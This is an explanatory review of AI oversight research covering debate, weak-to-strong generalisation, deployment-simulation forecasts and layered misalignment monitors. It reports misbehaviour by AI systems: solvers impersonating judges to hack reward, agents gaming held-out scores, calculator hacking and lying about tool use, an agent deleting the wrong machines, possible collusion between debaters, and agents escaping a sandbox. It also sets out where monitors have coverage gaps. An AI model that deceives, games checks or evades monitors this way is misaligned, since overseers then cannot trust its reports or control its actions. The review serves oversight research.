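The early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates about the same kind of story questions did not make judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge and let the debaters read and quote from it. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the story, and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. The judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

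Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, and let the judge see the whole problem. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

When the story is hidden, the judge mainly lacks evidence, which a debater can supply by quoting the text. On a mathematics problem, the judge has all the evidence but must work out whether a step follows. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends hiding the text, arguing that this forces the judge to rely on the quality of the arguments. However, Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank in earlier studies when judges could read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence. Results with hidden text are therefore relevant to overseeing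 a system that has read more than its overseer could, such as the records of a month's work. They are much weaker evidence about overseeing a system whose reasoning the overseer can't follow.

Elasky and colleagues also investigated when debate helps with visible problems. In their version, a proposer answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and a critic says whether it agrees, but neither has to defend an assigned side. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

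| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 or 7.3, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

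Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers describe the pattern as a minimum level of ability that the judge must reach. Such a minimum would be a problem for debate, which is meant for judges far less able than the debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also found that debate suits stronger judges. Having two models work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

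### People who start with the wrong belief

The judges in these recent experiments were models, but the overseer in the original problem is often a person who already has opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological developments that few participants would know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two specific claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

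Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a change small enough to be due to chance. There were only two options, so people who ignored the debate and guessed at random would have averaged 50%, and more than half of the improvement could have come from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each condition, 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing.

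Combining the votes of small groups who had read the debate, with each vote weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate before deciding did not help further.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges that had not been given a false belief. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Of the two drops, only Claude's could be chance. Developers who want to use debate for training will mostly need AI judges, because people can't read millions of debates. Since the effect of debate differed between judges, they would have to test their particular judge before relying on it.

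### Training models through debate

Training debaters to win could make them more informative or just better at fooling the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained, while training consultants brought no such improvement. The task was again reading comprehension.

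Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a more demanding test at Google DeepMind. They trained one model both as a solver, which answered competition mathematics problems, and as a critic, which argued that the solver's answers were wrong. The judge, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the true answers but did not use them in this training. For comparison, they trained one solver with the judge but no critic, and another directly on the true answers.

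The solver trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the solver was trained on the true answers.

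A gain of two points is small, but the stability is valuable. Developers who lack the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic's length. In early runs without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length. Accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's shorter account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this. Even then, the critic used capital letters and called flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The limit also has a drawback, because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

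The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and keeping its verdicts short. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, but letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not help, but their debaters had not been trained to win, so they may have had fewer false criticisms to rebut.

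Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics, but with worse results. Their critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections, even as the solver became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them before training. Easy problems can also hide the opposite error, where a judge accepts wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that when a model learns to exploit a judge with no reference answers, the undeserved approval it gains is at most 1 minus its accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time can therefore gain at most five percentage points, however easily it fools the judge.

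Debate training would fail if the judge's approval rose while true accuracy fell, as happened with the solver that had no critic. Developers can check for this failure only on tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues most want to use debate for writing, open-ended research and questions of value, where developers would have to assume that the critic is as useful as it is on tasks they can check.

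### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Debate tries to improve the supervisor's judgement, whereas Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model could learn from a weak supervisor's judgements, mistakes included. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model labels questions and gets some of them wrong. Researchers train a larger model on those labels, then score it against the true answers. The larger model may copy the mistakes, or it may learn what the labels were meant to capture and do better than the small model.

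The usual measure is performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on true answers. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The strong model has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A value of zero means the strong model scored no better than its supervisor, and on new tasks that result would count against the method.

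The fraction of the performance gap recovered depends on which scores mark the ends of the gap. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the score of the solver trained without a critic: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45. Measured from the 66.7% of problems the judge model could solve on its own, debate recovered about 76% and training without a critic about 56%. Both baselines are valid, but the 45% can't be compared with figures from weak-to-strong experiments. The measure is also unstable when the gap is narrow. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a chance difference of one point in the trained model's score changes the result by 50 percentage points.

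In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. This work was a forerunner of Chen and colleagues' search for alignment training methods. The models being trained learned to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

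The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see each score, so the test set was no longer really held out. They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some retrained the same method with many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time and used the score to tell whether the new answer was right. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor irrelevant.

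For a fairer test, the researchers applied the agents' methods to new tasks. The best method also worked on judging mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's own preferences well enough, and they tried only one way of doing so.

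A more basic doubt about the analogy is also that the mistakes in these experiments came from a small model, while a future system would learn from people. If that system can predict people's mistakes, it may score better in training by giving the answer they would mark as correct than by giving the true one. A high recovery rate with a small model's mistakes doesn't rule this out.

### When the debaters are honest, or wrong together

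If the models in an experiment are honest, a good result shows only that the judge can use honest help. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment corrected a model that made mistakes but, as far as anyone knows, was not trying to mislead them. Assigning a debater the wrong answer makes the test harder, though perhaps not by much. Carro and colleagues had to tell their debaters to stick to a line of argument, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. A model that tries hard to deceive may still mislead a judge who resists half-hearted attempts.

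Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction because correct answers won more often. They call this a mild test, since a model can drop an instruction more easily than a goal it acquired in training. A stronger test would use a planted fault that gives the solver a reason to deceive.

Debate also can't expose an error that neither debater notices. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly, and a critic built from the same model shares half of those misconceptions. Then 10% of all answers are wrong and go unchallenged, even if the judge decides every dispute correctly. Using different models should help, and Carro and colleagues found some evidence for this among judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% of the time versus 8.6%). In panels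 of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8% versus 11.1%).

The critic might also notice an error and keep quiet. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems are trying as hard as they can to win, and that misaligned systems could easily collude. They hope to begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude. The accuracies above don't test whether training can begin early enough, because there is no sign that any of these debaters colluded.

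### Persuasion without information

Debate also assumes that people are more easily persuaded of true things than of false ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people in conversations about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

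Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, that number correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

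Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. The persuasive effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but that would not help an overseer whose approval takes effect immediately.

These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argued the other side. They also concerned opinions, which have no answer key. An opponent might have exposed the false claims, but people who can't tell whether a claim is true may also be unable to tell which of two debaters is right about it, unless the debaters reduce it to something people can check themselves.

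The successful debates with people and the successful debate training both used short arguments, with at most 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' experiment and 150 for DeepMind's critic. This restricted the volume of text that made the AI systems so persuasive, so the results offer little support for using debate on questions that need long explanations. Researchers could test debate under those conditions by using questions with known answers, longer arguments and more persuasive debaters. If human judges then became more confident but less accurate, that would be strong evidence against relying on debate to oversee systems that can out-argue them.

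## Forecasts of behaviour after release, checked against the outcome

The experiments with weaker judges needed questions with known answers. Developers don't know in advance what a model will do after release, but they can write down what they expect and then compare it with what happens.

An explanation given after the outcome is known is much weaker evidence than a forecast. Suppose a new model misreports the results of its tools three times as often as the old one. Its developers might say that users are bringing it harder work. If the rate had fallen, they might have credited their training. If they would have had an explanation for either outcome, the fact that their explanation fits is very little evidence that it is correct.

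A forecast of behaviour after release tests the forecasting method because it can turn out wrong. Suppose developers predict that the rate of a failure will fall within a narrow range, and that a good method would be right 80% of the time and a worthless one 10%. A correct forecast is then eight times as likely from the good method, so it raises a 50% belief that the method is good to 89%, while a miss lowers it to 18%. But anyone can predict that a rare failure will stay rare, so a fair test also compares the forecast with a simple rule, such as assuming that the rate will not change.

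In preregistration, researchers deposit their predictions and the rule for scoring them in a dated record before they see the results. Anyone can then check whether they changed either to suit the outcome.

### Replaying old conversations

Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used deployment simulation to make such forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has seven steps:

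1. **Sample past conversations.** Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details.
2. **Keep the opening.** They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. **Let the new model answer.** The unreleased model writes the next reply.
4. **Audit the answers.** An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any they care about to their list.
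5. **Freeze the grader.** For each kind of misbehaviour, they fix the written instructions that a grading model will follow.
6. **Forecast the rates.** If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
7. **Measure again after release.** The same grader reads real conversations with the new model.

The share of flagged replies in a random sample of real traffic is an estimate of how often users will see a failure, because the sample contains each kind of request about as often as users send it. A score on a set of difficult prompts doesn't estimate that rate, because users seldom send such prompts.

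Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded, meaning that the researchers fixed them before looking at the measured rates. They preregistered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the forecast period had ended. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The revised forecasts are therefore a fair test in that the team made them without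 seeing the measured rates, though it could still have picked up hints from a model that was already in public use.

### What the forecasts got right

The researchers compared the simulation with the difficult prompts OpenAI already used in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

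Those percentages mean that the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. All 13 cases concerned disallowed content. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the test predicted no change because no model had failed on any prompt. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was correct for 84% of large changes.

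OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 pairs of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7.

For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Using GPT-5.2's measured rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

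The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | Measured rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
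| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the strongest evidence for the method. The rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. A developer who assumed no change would have missed a large increase in an already common kind of deception.

### No better than assuming no change

The main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change over all 20 categories, and the results did not support it. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the loss is

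loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

and a lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher.

The researchers tested what chance could produce by assuming that neither method was better, so the difference in each category could as easily have gone the other way. They reversed the differences in every possible combination, more than a million in all. The simulation did at least as well as it actually had in 66% of the combinations, which gives the p-value of 0.66.

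This result depends heavily on fabricated facts, the category for replies that present something as true although the model's reasoning indicates otherwise. This category was the most common, and the forecast was less than half the true rate. Without this category, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. The registration had listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected this error.

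The forecasts did better against the difficult-prompts baseline (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count the result as confirmation. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made entirely before release, did not clearly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against difficult prompts).

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a rule that predicts no change. The simulation was closer than that rule in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less. They argue that large changes matter most, which seems right, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. A large forecast change doesn't reliably identify them either. The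 forecasts implied that fabricated facts would halve and calculator hacking would fall by about 85% from the rates measured for GPT-5.2, but both became more common.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The answer may well be correct, but the model gives a false impression of how it got there. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

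The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 but later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The no-change rule would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

An error like this could have two sources. The simulated environment may differ from the real one, for example in how the tools respond, or users may have different conversations with the new model from those they had with the old one. The researchers separated the two with an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations:

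- **Environment:** they compared this simulation with GPT-5.4's real rates. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so a difference points to the simulated environment.
- **Conversations:** they compared it with the original forecast, which used openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and environment are the same, so a difference points to the change in conversations.

The two errors can partly cancel, but the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

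This explanation was given after the outcome, so it needs its own test. It is better than most such explanations because the extra simulation could have shown instead that conversations had changed too much for old ones to be useful. If it is right, the next scored forecasts should have much smaller extreme errors.

The rate being forecast also changes over time. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues drew openings from a long period, and they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

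### Finding failures that nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that simulation can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers' automated audit found the behaviour in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. But they already knew about it by then, and it was fairly common. They describe the result as limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

The forecast for GPT-5.4, made in advance, was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A new kind of misbehaviour occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Concluding that the forecast held assumes that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. The auditing agents in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments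 missed many planted faults even when they could question the model at length, so this assumption needs more support than one rediscovered behaviour.

### Whether the model could tell

If a model recognises the simulation as a test, the forecast may describe only how it behaves in tests. The researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's real conversations, simulated ones and six groups of traditional tests, and judge whether each came from a test. According to OpenAI, the copy judged 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones to be tests. For the traditional tests the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

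The results were similar for the model's own reasoning. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of test runs, depending on the group of tests. The model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

This is good evidence that the simulation avoids the usual cues, and with them most of the distortion that Hsu and Arnesen found when models guessed a test's purpose wrongly. It doesn't show whether a model recognises the simulation without saying so in its written reasoning. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they don't sound like its own.

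### Agents and their tools

Behaviour is harder to forecast for agents than for chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and researchers can't let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex.

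To make the stand-in convincing, the researchers gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a model a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, where 50% would mean the model could not tell the endings apart. The researchers had tuned the stand-in against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% may overstate how convincing the stand-in is. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in the simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation is realistic.

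### A version that outsiders can repeat

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's traffic, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Three newer models each answered the opening messages of 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, not much better than chance. Outsiders usually can't see private traffic or a model's full chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error on the deception categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

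An outside group could use this method to compare models from several companies before or after release, but it could score its forecasts only if each company published the real rates. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, since it consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models.

### What a good forecast leaves open

Even an accurate forecast applies only to the kind of traffic it was based on. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, developers who build on the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Someone planning misuse might well choose to use the models in one of these ways.

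The simulation also stops after one new reply. Early experiments showed no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but a single reply can't reveal whether a model would gradually give way to a persistent user, or whether a user would change tactics after a refusal.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two failure rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader recognises only half of the real failures, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 and a measured rate of 10 match even though the true rate is 20. A model that learned to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought could lower both numbers without behaving better. To catch this, someone would have to check a sample of replies by other means.

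OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, or extrapolating from near misses as Jones and colleagues did. Neither would help if the failure depends on a new ability that no past conversation required.

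For common failures, though, deployment simulation tests a stronger claim than a fixed test can. A developer can use it to predict how often a failure will occur in ordinary use, then measure the rate after release to see whether the prediction was wrong.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but they have been hard to score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the company's harassment rules before other safeguards acted. The card described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

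Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company could not fairly score those forecasts because it had since changed its simulation too much. The new card forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 on harassment. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement since April therefore probably reflects a change in measurement. Thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the attention to real traffic but noted that changes in method had made many of the card's figures incompatible with earlier ones.

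For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. Its predictions included 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for the number of categories, so with 20 categories and no real changes, about two would still be expected to count as significant.

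The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low. OpenAI checked the improved simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors on misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

One forecast about agents can be compared with an outcome. The simulation of internal coding work suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, and when it could not find them, it deleted work on three others. The match between simulation and real use is encouraging for the method, but some of the replayed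 tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of the model, so the simulation's result was not purely a forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear prediction that real use could contradict. After the GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI said it would prioritise being able to score forecasts in future cards. It could do that while still improving its methods if it kept a frozen copy of each old grader and simulation and reran them after release.

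## Monitoring systems in use

Developers can score a forecast only if they keep watching the model after release. They also watch it during training and while their own staff use it, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. A monitor is a classifier, model or person that reviews a system's activity for signs of misbehaviour. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so many monitors are now AI models. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a common arrangement in which monitors flag suspicious transcripts and human reviewers decide whether the activity is a problem and how to respond.

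A monitor checks real work instead of test tasks and can run for as long as the work lasts, so it is well suited to detecting failures that appear late. But if it raises no alarms, the system may be behaving well, or the monitor may be missing the failures.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought or its internal activity. Actions include the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. A reliable log can prove that an agent deleted a customer's files, whatever the agent's reasoning was. But the log may not show whether the deletion was a mistake, and it may come too late to prevent the harm.

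The chain of thought can reveal a model's intention before the model acts on it. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and then fakes it, the text is strong evidence that it did so deliberately. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of good conduct, because models don't write down everything that affects what they do.

Probes read a model's internal activity, so they don't depend on what it writes. They also take little compute to run. But a probe's reading is hard to interpret on its own, as the blue team in the sandbagging game found.

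People disagree about how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Professor Chris Potts has argued that monitoring the agents' reasoning would have given only imprecise signals that the infrastructure's records already supplied. This is plausible for an escape, because an internet connection from a machine that should have none is suspicious whatever the agent was thinking. It is less plausible for an agent that misreports its results, because misreporting may leave no trace in a network log.

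### Coverage, detection and false alarms

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor reviews. A monitor's detection and false-alarm rates describe only the activity it reviews. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that outside evaluators check coverage and detection separately. The two also propose checking that the monitors are trusted, since developers often build them from their own internal models.

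If a monitor covers 90% of activity and detects 90% of the failures there, it catches 81% of all failures, provided that failures are equally common in the other 10%. If they all happen in the other 10%, it catches none. The July incident began in evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so their detection rate made no difference. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* also reports that outside reviewers found a separate gap, which may have left about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor unreviewed between May and July.

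High coverage makes false alarms harder to manage. Suppose a monitor reviews a million sessions, ten of which contain a serious failure. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches nine of the ten and flags about 10,000 harmless sessions. Only about one flag in 1,100 marks a serious failure. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

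The flag is still informative. A session with a serious failure is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one, so a flag raises the chance of a serious failure from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,100. A flagged session is still almost certainly harmless because the base rate, the share of all sessions with a serious failure, is so low. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

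Developers can get closer to that figure by checking in stages. If a second monitor with the same error rates reviews only the flagged sessions, about eight real failures and 100 false alarms remain. A third leaves about seven real failures and one false alarm. This works only if the monitors' errors are independent. If all three monitors tend to flag the same harmless sessions, most of the false alarms will remain. Later stages also can't recover failures that the first one missed.

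### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses stages of this kind. The company published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) on 29 October, three months after the Hugging Face incident. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe the system's four layers:

- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes, which look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
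- **Layer 1** is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- **Layer 2** is an investigative agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.
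- **Layer 3** compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses it for sensitive work, including training runs and internal use of Codex.

The early layers use little computing power and the later ones use more. OpenAI has not yet established whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. Internal Codex traffic and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward, go straight to Layer 1.

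In an October post, OpenAI reported monitoring every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where a model runs with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published in November, describes monitoring that covers most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Both statements concern coverage, and Diario TI notes that the October post gave no detection rates.

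False alarms have already limited how OpenAI uses the system. High-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, but too many are false for the company to keep staff on call for all its traffic at all hours. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Some critical alerts already pause the work automatically, so a false one interrupts a training run.

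### Estimating what the monitors missed

The flagged sessions can show how many alarms were false, but not how many failures went unflagged. The random 5% helps in estimating the unflagged failures because it was chosen without using the probes.

Suppose the probes leave a million sessions unflagged and Layer 1 reviews 50,000 of them at random. If it finds ten failures, the estimate for the whole million is

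10 / 50,000 × 1,000,000 = 200

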